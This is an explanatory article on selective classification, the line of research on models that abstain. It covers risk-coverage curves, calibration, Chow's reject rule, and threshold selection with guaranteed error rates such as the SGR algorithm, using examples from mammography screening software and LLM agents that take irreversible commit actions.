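# Selective classification and abstention: from declining to answer to handing the task to a person

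## Classifiers, confidence scores and agents

Selective classification is a branch of machine learning that deals with models that may decline to answer. An ordinary classifier labels every input, even when the input is unclear. A selective classifier can instead return a response usually written "don't know" when its prediction is likely to be wrong. It answers fewer cases in order to make fewer mistakes on the ones it does answer. In many settings, a person handles the rest.

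In Germany's breast cancer screening programme, two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms (X-ray images of the breast). *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes software that radiologists at 12 screening sites could use while reading. The software scores each examination from 0 (maximally unsuspicious) to 1 (maximally suspicious). It tags an examination "normal" if the score is below a low threshold, and raises an alert if the score is above a high threshold and the radiologist has just judged the images unsuspicious. It makes no prediction about examinations in between, so they get no tag or alert. The developers set the thresholds so that about 60% of examinations would get the normal tag and 1.5% would trigger the alert, which leaves nearly 40% without a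 prediction. Radiologists still read every examination and make the decision, so withholding a prediction only changes what they see on the screen.

### Classifiers, loss and held-out data

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, such as an image, and returns one label from a finite list, such as "normal" or "suspicious". In a deep neural network the function consists of many layers of arithmetic, whose coefficients a training procedure has fitted to labelled examples. A loss function ℓ(f(x), y) puts a cost on returning f(x) when the true label is y. The simplest is the 0/1 loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The average loss over everything the classifier might meet is its true risk:

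R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

The 0/1 loss counts every mistake equally, so the true risk is the error rate. This is mathematically convenient but unrealistic in a clinic, where missing a cancer and recalling a healthy patient for more tests are not equally serious. Other loss functions can make some mistakes count for more than others.

Nobody can compute the true risk, because it is an average over an unknown distribution P. The average loss over m labelled cases, (1/m) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), serves as an estimate. The estimate is fair only on held-out data, meaning cases that played no part in building the system being tested. A network can memorise its training examples, so a low error rate on them is weak evidence about new ones. Similarly, a threshold chosen because it worked well on certain cases will tend to perform better on those cases than on new ones. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective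 Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, therefore split the validation images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, into two halves of about 5,000. They chose the threshold on one half and tested it on the other. The developers of the German screening software likewise took their thresholds from separate, older data.

Generalizing from a sample to future cases assumes that every case, in the sample and afterwards, is drawn independently from the same distribution P. Statisticians abbreviate this as i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed". Independence fails when cases are related. For example, twenty scans of one woman carry less information than single scans of twenty women. The distribution changes when the equipment or the population changes.

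*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports such a change. The team had set the threshold of Google's mammography system on data from 2016. When they ran the system at two London screening services in 2023, without affecting anyone's care, it marked 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other. Both rates were higher than intended, and the team had to adjust the threshold after about two weeks. Only the threshold was wrong, because the system still separated cancers from normal scans about as well as before.

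### Ranking and calibration

To abstain, a classifier needs some indication of which predictions are likely to be wrong. A confidence score, written κ(x), gives each prediction a number that should be higher when the prediction is more likely to be right. (The German screening score measures suspicion, so confidence is high at both ends of its scale and low in the middle.) Geifman and El-Yaniv define a selective classifier as a pair of functions (f, g), where f makes the prediction and g compares κ(x) with a threshold θ. The classifier returns f(x) if κ(x) is at least θ, and "don't know" otherwise.

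The most common confidence score for a neural network comes from its last layer. The network computes a raw number zⱼ for each label j, and the softmax function turns these numbers into positive values that add up to 1:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ / T) / Σₖ exp(zₖ / T)

The constant T, called the temperature, is normally 1. Raw numbers of 2, 1 and 0 for three labels then give softmax values of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts the first label, and the largest value, 0.67, is its confidence score, called the "softmax response". The formula doesn't ensure that the network is right 67% of the time when it outputs 0.67, although the score looks like a probability. Raising T to 2 lowers the score to 0.51 without changing the predicted label.

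Two different properties can make a confidence score good. A score ranks well if right predictions get higher values than wrong ones. It is calibrated if its values match observed frequencies. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, write perfect calibration as a condition on the score s(X) and the predicted label ŷ(X):

Pr(Y = ŷ(X) | s(X) = t) = t, for every t between 0 and 1

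Predictions with a score of 0.8 should be right 80% of the time. Three cases show how the two properties differ. Each row below represents a thousand similar scans.

| Scans | Prediction | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First thousand | right | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Second thousand | right | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| Third thousand | wrong | 0.97 | 0.67 |

Score A ranks the predictions perfectly, so a threshold of 0.98 keeps every right one and rejects every wrong one. But it is badly off as a probability. It assigns 97% to predictions that are all wrong, and it averages 98% over a set in which two thirds are right. Score B is calibrated, because it gives all three thousand predictions 0.67 and two thousand of them are right. It is useless for abstention, since any threshold accepts either all the scans or none.

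A model's overall accuracy is also separate from how well its confidence scores distinguish right predictions from wrong ones. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) show this in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* with two imaginary stock-market models. Model A is right 95% of the time and assigns a confidence of 0.95 to every prediction. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but assigns 0.6 to its right predictions and 0.4 to its wrong ones. An investor who acts only on model B's 0.6 predictions never makes a mistake. Model A offers many more chances to invest, but each carries a 5% risk of error that no confidence threshold can reduce.

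One can repair calibration after training by checking on held-out data how often predictions at each score are right, then mapping the old scores to corrected ones. If the map is strictly increasing, the cases stay in the same order. Rabanser and Papernot point out that, for any given share of cases answered, the classifier then accepts the same cases as before and makes the same errors on them. Temperature scaling, which fits T to held-out data, is a partial exception. With three or more labels, changing T can make two cases swap places, because the softmax value depends on all the raw numbers, not just the largest.

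Ranking cases correctly is enough when someone sets the threshold θ from held-out errors. They move θ until the error rate among accepted cases is low enough, so the scale of the score doesn't matter. Ranking is also enough for plotting how errors fall as a model answers fewer cases, and for choosing a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. Calibration matters when a decision uses the number itself. A rule that weighs the expected loss from a mistake against a fixed penalty for abstaining needs a real probability. So does comparing the model's chance of being right on a scan with a radiologist's. A reviewer who sees "90% sure" will also read it as a probability. Galil and colleagues add that calibration matters when the model must answer every time and users want to know how far to trust each answer.

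### Agents, trajectories and commit actions

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. When it is used once to answer a question, it resembles a classifier, and many of the methods above still apply. An agent is a language model running in a loop. The model writes a tool call, which is a structured request such as a flight search with a date and destination. A surrounding program executes the request and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes another call or a message to the user. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that also break goals into plans, retrieve documents, maintain a memory and exchange messages with other agents.

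The full record of such a run is called a trajectory. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) represents a trajectory as T turns. At turn i, the agent emits an action Aᵢ, either a tool call or a message to the user, and receives an observation Oᵢ from its environment. After the last turn, a single yes-or-no value records whether the task succeeded. An agent's confidence score therefore has to apply to the whole trajectory, whereas a classifier's applies to one answer.

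Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, give an example that makes the difference concrete. A user asks a travel agent (the software kind) to cancel an outbound flight and book a window seat on the next departure. Liu and colleagues sort the tools an agent can call into three groups. Lookup tools read information, verify tools check a condition, and commit tools change something outside the agent. A call to a commit tool, such as a payment, a deletion or a cancellation, is a commit action. A careful trajectory for the travel request might run like this:

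1. Look up the existing reservation.
2. Search the next departure for a free window seat.
3. Verify that the fare rules allow the change.
4. Cancel the old flight (a commit action).
5. Book the new seat (a commit action).
6. Tell the user what happened.

Liu and colleagues saw leading models follow a different order. The agent cancelled the user's flight, then searched for another and found nothing suitable. It accurately reported that the rebooking had failed, but the user no longer had a flight. Even the careful order can fail, because another customer can buy the seat between steps 2 and 5. Booking before cancelling prevents this, at the risk of paying for two flights.

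A classifier that returns "don't know" changes nothing, so a radiologist can still read the scan from scratch. Up to step 3, the travel agent can also stop without changing anything, though the user loses a little time. After step 4 it no longer can, and whoever continues needs the task state, which is everything required to carry on from that point. Here the task state includes the goal (a window seat on the next departure), what the agent has done (found and cancelled a reservation), what has changed as a result (the old seat is back on sale, and a refund may be on its way) and what is pending (the new booking). It also includes what is still unknown, such as whether the airline would reverse the cancellation or whether the user would accept an aisle seat.

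The independence assumption is also harder to justify for agents. Each step takes the agent's own earlier outputs as input, so a misread date at step 1 spoils the search at step 2 and the booking at step 5. Lin and colleagues note that the i.i.d. assumption does not generally hold for a system that interacts with its environment over many steps, so one can infer little about the whole run from good calibration at each step. Suppose a run has ten steps, each of which goes right 95% of the time and has a stated confidence of 0.95. The step scores are perfectly calibrated, but the share of error-free runs depends on how the errors are distributed. It is about 60% if errors are independent, 95% if they all fall in the same runs, and 50% if no run contains more than one. One can instead treat each trajectory as a single case, and trajectories on unrelated tasks may well be close to independent.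 However, a score for the finished trajectory comes too late to prevent an action such as a cancellation.

### History

Research on machines that can decline to answer predates deep learning by decades. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated the reading of characters corrupted by bad printing and noisy devices as a problem in statistical decision theory, and looked for the lowest error rate at a given rejection rate. Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener reformulated the subject in terms of risk and coverage in 2010, and Geifman and El-Yaniv applied that framework to deep neural networks in 2017. Their examples included a driver who takes over from a self-driving car and medical experts who handle rejected cases, but the mathematics did not account for how well those people would do. From 2018 onward, researchers began to train models that consider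 the person's accuracy when deciding which cases to defer. Work on agents came later. Among the 120 core papers in the survey by Lin and colleagues, it is nearly absent before 2024, forms a distinct wave through 2025 and grows quickly in 2026. Research on when an agent should stop is newer still. Liu and colleagues, writing in 2026, knew of no systematic framework for testing this when they submitted their paper, but knew of two other groups working on the same problem at the same time.

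## The trade-off between risk and coverage

Any classifier can reach a low error rate by answering only the easiest cases. A selective classifier's error rate therefore means little without the share of cases it answers.

### Coverage and selective risk

The selection function g returns 1 when the classifier gives its prediction f(x) and 0 when it withholds it. Coverage is the average of g over all the cases the classifier might meet, or simply the probability that it answers a new case:

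φ(f, g) = E[g(X)]

Selective risk is the average loss on the cases it answers:

R(f, g) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / φ(f, g)

Multiplying by g(X) removes the loss on every withheld case, but the average in the numerator still runs over all cases. Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 scans, answers 600 of them and gets 12 of those wrong. The numerator is 12/1,000, or 1.2%. Dividing by the coverage of 0.6 gives 2%, the error rate among the answers given. Without the division, the classifier could lower its measured risk by abstaining at random. Withholding a random half of its answers would reduce the 1.2% to about 0.6%, but the remaining answers would be no more reliable, and the selective risk would stay at about 2%.

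A classifier that answers everything has a coverage of 1, and its selective risk equals its true risk. For a classifier that answers nothing, the formula gives 0/0, so the selective risk is undefined. On held-out data, the estimate of selective risk uses only the answered cases, so with 1,000 labelled scans and a coverage of 5%, it uses just 50 scans.

### The risk-coverage curve

Each threshold θ gives one pair of coverage and selective risk, and the risk-coverage curve plots all of these pairs. To draw it, one sorts held-out cases from most to least confident, then computes the error rate among the first case, the first two, the first three and so on. Take ten cases where the classifier is wrong at ranks 5, 8 and 10:

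| Rank of the last case answered | Prediction at that rank | Coverage | Errors so far | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | right | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | right | 30% | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | right | 40% | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | wrong | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 6 | right | 60% | 1 | 16.7% |
| 7 | right | 70% | 1 | 14.3% |
| 8 | wrong | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 9 | right | 90% | 2 | 22.2% |
| 10 | wrong | 100% | 3 | 30% |

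The classifier makes no errors at 40% coverage and is wrong 30% of the time when it has to answer everything. Between these two points, the risk rises and falls. When coverage shrinks from 70% to 50%, the risk rises from 14.3% to 20%, because the classifier withholds two right answers (ranks 6 and 7) and keeps the wrong one at rank 5. Withholding the least confident answer lowers the risk if that answer was wrong, but raises it if the answer was right and an error remains among the others.

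A perfect ranking would put the three errors at ranks 8, 9 and 10. The risk would be zero up to 70% coverage, then rise to 12.5%, 22.2% and 30% as the classifier answered the last three cases. Both curves end at 30% because the order of the cases doesn't matter once the classifier answers all of them.

Bumps in a curve can come from chance. For example, the prediction at rank 5 may have had a 95% probability of being right but happened to be wrong. These bumps flatten out as the sample grows. If the risk still rises at lower coverage in a very large sample, the confidence score ranks some cases in the wrong order. If a score sorted cases by their true probability of error, the curve would never rise as coverage shrinks, because each step would remove cases at least as risky as those that remain.

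Bumps also matter when someone chooses a threshold. Suppose they want a risk of at most 15%, so they start with a strict threshold and loosen it until the risk first exceeds 15%. They will stop at 40% coverage. But the threshold at 70% coverage also meets the limit, and it answers three more cases. (Whether either threshold would keep its error rate on new cases is a separate statistical question.)

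The curve can also be used to compare confidence scores for the same network. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They used the softmax response and Monte Carlo dropout, which measures how much the network's output varies when random parts of the network are switched off. At 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with the softmax response and more than 20% with dropout. Because the network was the same, the difference came entirely from which photographs it declined to label.

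### A price, a cap or a floor

A curve shows the available combinations of risk and coverage, but someone still has to choose one. They can state what they want in one of three standard ways, by setting a penalty for abstaining, a maximum risk or a minimum coverage.

The price is the oldest approach. Chow started in 1957 from preassigned weights for the consequences of each decision, and Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for rejecting cases. Let a wrong answer cost 1, a right answer cost 0 and an abstention cost c. If the most probable label for some case has a probability p of being right, then:

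- answering costs 1 − p on average
- abstaining costs c
- abstaining is cheaper when 1 − p > c, which is the same as p < 1 − c

The classifier should therefore abstain when its probability of being right is below 1 − c, where c is the penalty for abstaining as a fraction of the penalty for a wrong answer. If c is 0.1, it answers only when it has at least a 90% chance of being right. If a wrong answer costs €5,000 and abstaining means paying €50 for a second opinion, c is 0.01 and the threshold is 99%.

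In *Learning with Rejection*, the penalty for abstaining might represent the cost of additional medical tests or of routing a caller from an automated telephone system to a human representative. A high enough penalty rules out abstention altogether. With two labels, the more probable one always has a probability of at least one half, so a classifier should always answer if the penalty for abstaining is 0.5 or more. This is why Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, restate Chow's rule for two classes with a threshold of at least one half.

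Chow also found that one can calculate the error rate from rejection rates alone, if one knows them for every threshold, meaning the error probability above which the classifier withholds an answer. Suppose that lowering the threshold from 0.11 to 0.10 makes the classifier withhold answers on another 200 scans out of 10,000. Each of those scans had an error probability between 10% and 11%, so withholding the answers avoids between 20 and 22 errors on average. Adding up such steps gives the expected number of errors at any threshold, without labelled cases.

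Chow's rule gives the best trade-off when the true probabilities are known. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that it no longer does when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Suppose a network labels some scans "normal" with a stated probability of 0.95 but is right about only 85% of them, while its probabilities for "suspicious" are accurate. A single threshold of 0.9 would accept those "normal" predictions even though their accuracy is below 90%. A higher threshold for "normal" alone would correct this.

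Someone who sets a cap λ on selective risk wants the highest coverage that keeps the risk at or below λ. Someone who sets a floor ω under coverage wants the lowest risk with a coverage of at least ω. A floor makes sense when staff can handle only a certain number of withheld cases a day. The table applies each approach to the ten cases above:

| What one sets | What one looks for | Setting | Best choice |
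|---|---|---|---|
| A price c for each withheld case | Lowest total of errors and prices | c = 0.4 | Answer seven cases |
| A cap λ on selective risk | Highest coverage | λ = 15% | Answer seven cases |
| A floor ω under coverage | Lowest selective risk | ω = 60% | Answer seven cases |

If each error adds a penalty of 1 and each abstention adds 0.4, the total penalty is 2.2 with seven answers, from one error and three abstentions. It is 2.4 with four answers and 3 with all ten. If the rule is instead a minimum coverage, 60% would be enough, but 70% has a lower risk in this example.

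### Why the three approaches agree

The settings in the table were picked to give the same answer, but *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) proves more generally that the three problems lead to the same kind of optimal strategy if the distribution of cases is known. The classifier finds the label with the lowest expected loss and compares that loss, which the paper calls the conditional risk r(x), with a threshold α. It answers if r(x) is below α and abstains if r(x) is above α. With the 0/1 loss, r(x) is the probability that the label is wrong.

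An exchange argument shows why a threshold is optimal. Suppose a classifier answers a group of cases that it gets wrong 30% of the time, and abstains on an equally large group that it would get wrong 10% of the time. If it swapped the two groups, its coverage would stay the same and its risk would fall. So the original choice can't be optimal for any required minimum coverage. It can't be optimal for a maximum allowed risk either, because after the swap the classifier could answer more cases without exceeding that maximum.

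When many cases fall exactly at the confidence threshold, the best strategy may be to answer a random fraction of them. For example, say a classifier is always right on half of all cases and wrong 20% of the time on the other half, and its risk is capped at 5%. Answering only the easy half gives a risk of 0%, and answering everything gives 10%. The classifier gets the most coverage within the cap by answering all the easy cases and a random third of the hard ones, which gives a risk of exactly 5% at 67% coverage. This is why the theory lets g(x), the probability of answering, take values between 0 and 1. When confidence scores vary continuously, ties are rare and the classifier doesn't need to randomise.

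Franc and colleagues show that a threshold on r(x) remains optimal for any fixed classifier f, not only the best possible one. This covers the usual case in practice, where someone wants to add a reject option to a trained network. They also show that any score that ranks cases in the same order can replace r(x), so calibration matters only to someone who applies Chow's threshold of 1 − c directly.

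Many earlier methods trained the classifier and its reject option together for a single penalty for rejecting an input. Franc and colleagues point out that these methods require retraining whenever the penalty changes, whereas a score with an adjustable threshold doesn't. They credit the cap on risk and the floor on coverage to Pietraszek's 2005 work on two-class problems, but the idea of the floor goes back to Chow's 1957 paper.

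### Does a risk cap avoid the need for a price?

Geifman and El-Yaniv accept that penalties for errors and abstentions are useful where people can quantify them, but think that this is often unrealistic. Their example is an autopilot that disengages and hands control to the driver. It's hard to say how large the penalty for one disengagement should be compared with that for one driving error. The consequences may not even have the same units, as with a missed tumour and an hour of a radiologist's time. An error rate is easier to discuss, and a hospital or regulator may already have a limit in mind.

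Choosing a cap also implicitly sets a penalty for withholding an answer. Franc and Prusa (2019), in *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty*, show that an optimal classifier with cap λ has a threshold on conditional risk of γ = λ + b, where b is the amount by which the riskiest answered cases may exceed the cap. This threshold plays the same role as the penalty in Chow's rule. In the example with easy and hard cases, the cap is 5% but the threshold is 20%, because the errors on the hard cases are averaged with the perfect answers on the easy ones. Someone who sets that cap acts as if one error were as bad as five withheld answers.

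Published results can be used to estimate how many answers a stricter error cap withholds for each error it avoids. On CIFAR-10, Geifman and El-Yaniv's classifier answered 78.6% of about 5,000 test images with its error rate capped at 1%, and 84.7% with a cap of 2%. The actual error rates were 0.92% and 1.49%. The looser cap thus added about 305 answers, of which about 27 (9%) were wrong. Choosing the 1% cap therefore means withholding about 11 answers to avoid one error. This only makes sense if a withheld answer is less than about 9% as bad as an error, which isn't obvious from the caps alone.

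The implied price also depends on the mix of cases. If the error rate on the hard half in the earlier example rose from 20% to 40%, a 5% cap would imply a price of 0.4 instead of 0.2, even though nobody had changed the cap or decided that abstaining was twice as bad. With an explicit price, the threshold on the probability of being right stays the same, and risk and coverage change instead.

So Geifman and El-Yaniv's argument is a good reason to start from an error rate, but people still have to weigh errors against abstentions. Those who can't say in advance how many abstentions they would accept to avoid one error may still be able to judge a specific number. They can choose a cap on the error rate, work out how many answers are withheld for each error avoided, and reconsider the cap if that number looks absurd.

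### Learning never to err

The results so far assume either a known distribution or an already trained classifier. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) study what a learner can achieve from a finite set of labelled examples, and concentrate on the strictest possible cap, a risk of zero. They assume that the learner has a list of candidate classifiers, called hypotheses, one of which gives the true label for every case, so there are no wrong labels or ambiguous cases.

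Suppose the label of a lump depends only on its diameter in whole millimetres, from 1 to 30. A lump is "suspicious" if it measures at least k millimetres and "normal" otherwise, but k is unknown. This gives 30 hypotheses, one for each k from 1 to 30. The learner is given two examples, a normal lump of 9 mm and a suspicious one of 14 mm. Only the five hypotheses with k from 10 to 14 fit both. Under all five, lumps of up to 9 mm are normal and lumps of at least 14 mm are suspicious, so the learner can safely label those. The label of a lump of 10 to 13 mm depends on which of the five is correct, so the learner abstains.

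The version space is the set of hypotheses that fit all the training examples. El-Yaniv and Wiener's strategy answers only when every hypothesis in this set agrees. The true hypothesis always fits the examples, so it is in the version space, and a unanimous answer must match it. The learner therefore never errs on the cases it covers, which is a certainty rather than a high probability, and the strategy doesn't use a confidence score.

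No other strategy with the same certainty can cover more cases. Suppose another strategy answers "normal" for a 12 mm lump. The hypothesis with k = 11 fits all the training data and labels that lump "suspicious". Since that hypothesis might be the true one, the answer "normal" isn't certain to be correct.

The price of this certainty is coverage. For a finite list F of hypotheses, a set X of possible inputs and m training examples, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, coverage is at least

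1 − (1/m) · [ln 2 · min(|F|, |X|) + ln(1/δ)]

In the lump example, |F| and |X| are both 30. With δ = 0.05, a hundred training examples guarantee about 76% coverage, and a thousand guarantee about 98%. But the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of hypotheses. With a million hypotheses and at least as many possible inputs, the formula guarantees nothing until the learner has about 693,000 examples. The corresponding result for ordinary learning, which allows a few errors, depends only on the natural logarithm of the number of hypotheses, which is about 14 for a million hypotheses. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that one can't improve their bound much in general, because on some problems the strategy does cover this little.

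Infinite sets of hypotheses can be worse still, with zero coverage however many examples the learner has. El-Yaniv and Wiener consider all straight lines that could separate two classes of points in a plane, and place the points on two arcs that bulge towards each other. A new point sticks out slightly beyond the straight segment between its labelled neighbours, so some line that fits all the training data will separate it from them and give it the other label. This is true of every new point, so the learner abstains on all of them.

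The two arcs are a deliberately bad case. When the points come instead from a finite mixture of Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, El-Yaniv and Wiener obtain a coverage guarantee for linear classifiers. They also give a practical way to run the strategy without listing infinitely many lines. The learner adds the new point to the training data, first with one label and then with the other, checking each time whether a line can still separate the classes. If a line can separate them either way, the learner abstains.

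The assumption of noise-free data is much harder to satisfy. A single mislabelled scan can eliminate the true hypothesis from the version space, after which a unanimous answer may be wrong. In the later *Agnostic Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener allow for noisy data by no longer requiring perfection. The learner only has to do as well as the best hypothesis on its list on the cases it answers. They show that this is possible in theory under certain conditions, and that the share of cases the learner withholds shrinks as the training data grow. But the strategy requires finding the hypothesis with the fewest training errors, which can be computationally infeasible.

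### What happens to the withheld cases

Selective risk does not measure anything that happens after the classifier abstains. When g(x) is 0, the loss is multiplied by 0, so, as Franc and colleagues note, f's predictions on rejected cases can be arbitrary. Chow's penalty does count abstentions, but it is the same for every withheld case, whether the person who takes over finds it easy or gets it wrong. Two hospitals with the same classifier, threshold and mix of patients will have the same coverage and selective risk, even if an experienced radiologist reads the withheld scans within an hour at one and nobody looks at them for a month at the other.

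## Choosing a threshold with a guaranteed error rate

A simple way to cap selective risk is to try many thresholds on labelled cases and keep the loosest one whose error rate is within the cap. Two of the three reviewers of Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 paper asked how much its method improved on this rule. One of them expected little danger of overfitting with 5,000 labelled cases.

Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, tested the simple rule in simulations with 200 labelled cases and a 5% cap. The error rate on new cases exceeded the cap in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were overall. The rule picks a threshold whose observed error rate is just under the cap, so the true rate is about as likely to be above the cap as below it. A larger sample makes the overshoot smaller but not much rarer. *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal*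 (2024) likewise warns that its own calibration procedure, which searches for a threshold on a set of labels, doesn't by itself guarantee anything about new cases.

A guarantee requires a safety margin, so Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm, Selection with Guaranteed Risk (SGR), compares the cap with an upper bound on the true risk rather than with the observed error rate.

### How SGR works

SGR takes a trained classifier f, a confidence score κ, m labelled held-out cases, a target risk r\* and a small number δ, which is the probability of failure that the user will tolerate. It then follows these steps:

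1. Sort the m cases from least to most confident. The search range is the whole list.
2. Use the score of the case in the middle of the range as the threshold θ. The classifier answers this case and every more confident one.
3. Count the answered cases, n, and the errors among them, e.
4. Compute an upper bound b on the true selective risk from n, e and a failure allowance of δ/k. Here k is ⌈log₂ m⌉, the base-2 logarithm of m rounded up.
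5. If b is below r\*, continue in the less confident half of the range. Otherwise, continue in the more confident half.
6. Go back to step 2 until the search has tested k thresholds, then return the last threshold and its bound.

With 5,000 cases, k is 13. At the first threshold, the model answers 2,500 cases. If that threshold passes, the model answers 3,750 at the next one, and if it fails, 1,250. As printed, the algorithm returns the last threshold it tested, even if that one failed. Geifman and El-Yaniv's released code adds one more step, which goes back to the last threshold that passed.

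The bound in step 4 comes from the binomial distribution. If the true error rate among answered cases is b, the probability of seeing e or fewer errors in n cases is

Σⱼ₌₀ᵉ C(n, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j cases are wrong. This probability falls as b rises. SGR finds the b at which it equals δ/k, because with any higher error rate, a result this good would be rarer than δ/k. Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson bound. It is exact for losses of 0 and 1, whereas general-purpose formulas such as Hoeffding's inequality leave some slack. In Zhou and Wang's setting, with 200 labelled cases and a cap of 10%, the exact bound can certify a threshold that answers 73 cases without an error. Hoeffding's inequality would need 380, which is more than the whole sample.

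When there are no errors, the equation has a simple solution:

b = 1 − (δ/k)^(1/n)

With m = 5,000 and δ = 0.001, δ/k is about 0.000077. If the classifier answers 500 cases and gets every one right, the bound is still about 1.9%. Certifying a 1% error rate takes 943 answers without an error. A reviewer of Geifman and El-Yaniv's paper showed with the same formula that some targets are out of reach. With 500 labelled cases in total and the same δ, no classifier can get a bound below 1.8%, so SGR would reject every threshold for a stricter target.

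If the search finds a threshold that passes, the guarantee is

Pr{R(f, g) > r\*} < δ

The probability δ refers to the draw of the m labelled cases. If many hospitals each drew their own sample from the same population and ran SGR with δ = 0.001, fewer than one in a thousand should end up with a threshold whose true selective risk exceeds r\*. The probability that the next answer will be wrong is a separate quantity, which can be as high as r\* even when the guarantee holds.

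### The 2017 experiments

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested SGR on three image collections, with the softmax response as the confidence score and δ = 0.001. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (similar pictures in 100 classes), they used the VGG-16 network design and the split described earlier, with about 5,000 images in each half. For ImageNet, they used both VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and each half had about 25,000 images. The "top-5" version of the ImageNet task counts a prediction as right if the true label is among the network's five highest-ranked labels.

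The table shows one result for each collection. The last column shows what the binomial formula gives for the published coverage and error rate on the images used to set the threshold.

| Task and network | Target risk | Test coverage | Test error | Published bound | Bound from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% | 0.99% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 2% | 21.3% | 1.87% | 1.97% | 3.1% |
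| ImageNet top-5, ResNet-50 | 2% | 59.4% | 1.89% | 2.00% | 2.3% |

The test error was below the target in all 38 results that Geifman and El-Yaniv published. This is encouraging, but the results come from only four trained networks, and checking a failure rate of one in a thousand would take far more trials.

The last two columns should agree, but they don't. On CIFAR-10, the classifier answered 3,911 of the 5,000 images used to set the threshold and got 31 wrong. The formula gives a bound of about 1.5% for these results, or 1.3% without dividing δ by 13. To certify 1%, the classifier could have made at most 17 errors on that many images. The networks did reach the low error rates in the table, but the paper's formula does not support the stated 99.9% guarantee at those coverages. Applied as described, SGR would have chosen stricter thresholds and answered fewer images.

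### Thresholds that depend on the labels

For a threshold fixed in advance, the binomial bound fails with a probability of at most δ/k. Geifman and El-Yaniv add up these probabilities over the k steps, so the probability that the bound fails at one or more steps is at most δ. This method is called a union bound.

However, only SGR's first threshold is independent of the labels. Depending on the labels, the second threshold lets the model answer either 1,250 or 3,750 cases, and the third can be any of four. By the thirteenth step, the threshold could come from almost any case in the list. The search also loosens the threshold after good results, some of which are due to luck. The published proof applies the fixed-threshold bound at each step without accounting for this dependence, and none of the three reviewers raised it. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses SGR to decide when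 to trust a molecule's identification from its mass spectrum. It states that the bound is for a fixed threshold, then applies it to each step of the search in the same way.

The gap closes if the true risk never falls as the threshold loosens. Call a threshold bad if its true risk is above r\*, and good otherwise. Every threshold looser than a bad one is then also bad, and every threshold stricter than a good one is also good. Now consider how the search could pass a bad threshold for the first time:

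- If a good threshold fails by bad luck, the search moves to stricter thresholds. These are all good, so it can no longer reach a bad one.
- The search can therefore only reach a bad threshold if every good threshold so far has passed and every bad one has failed.
- Only one path through the list fits that description. It depends on which thresholds are truly good, not on luck with the labels, and it contains at most k thresholds.

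In this case, the union bound over k thresholds is enough to show that the threshold SGR returns is safe with the promised probability. But if the confidence score ranks some cases in the wrong order, the risk can fall as the threshold loosens, and the argument fails.

Zhou and Wang avoid the problem by dividing δ by the number of labelled cases, so that the bounds hold for every threshold the search could pick. This takes more data. With 5,000 cases and δ = 0.001, certifying a 1% error rate requires 1,535 answers without an error instead of 943.

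Another solution is to fix a short list of thresholds before looking at any labels. *ShiftGuard* (2026) does this for image classifiers, with 21 thresholds for each combination of five confidence methods and three sample sizes. It allows each of the resulting 315 bounds a failure probability of 0.05/315, so all of them hold at once with a probability of at least 95%. One can therefore look at all the bounds before choosing, and can even change the risk target afterwards without increasing the probability of failure. This helps anyone whose first target withholds too many answers. Running SGR again with a new target, by contrast, adds another chance of failure, and Geifman and El-Yaniv note that they did not correct for the six or seven targets in each of their tables.

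### Testing thresholds in a fixed order

Learn then Test is a more general framework that treats choosing a threshold as a series of statistical tests. For each threshold, the null hypothesis is that the risk exceeds the cap. A threshold is safe to use if its null hypothesis is rejected, and several multiple-testing methods can limit the chance of any false rejection.

One of them, fixed-sequence testing, uses the full δ for each test instead of dividing it. The procedure tests a list of thresholds, set in advance, from strictest to loosest. It stops at the first failure and returns the last threshold that passed. It can return a bad threshold only if it passes the first bad one on the list. That is a single threshold, fixed before anyone saw the labels, so the probability of passing it is at most δ, even if the risk goes up and down along the list. With δ = 0.001, certifying a 1% error rate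 takes 688 answers without an error, compared with 943 for SGR.

The search ends at the first failure, so it can miss a looser threshold that also meets the cap, as in the earlier example with ten cases. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) uses a formula with the same restriction, accepting a threshold only if all stricter ones also meet the cap. The formula's guarantee is for very large samples.

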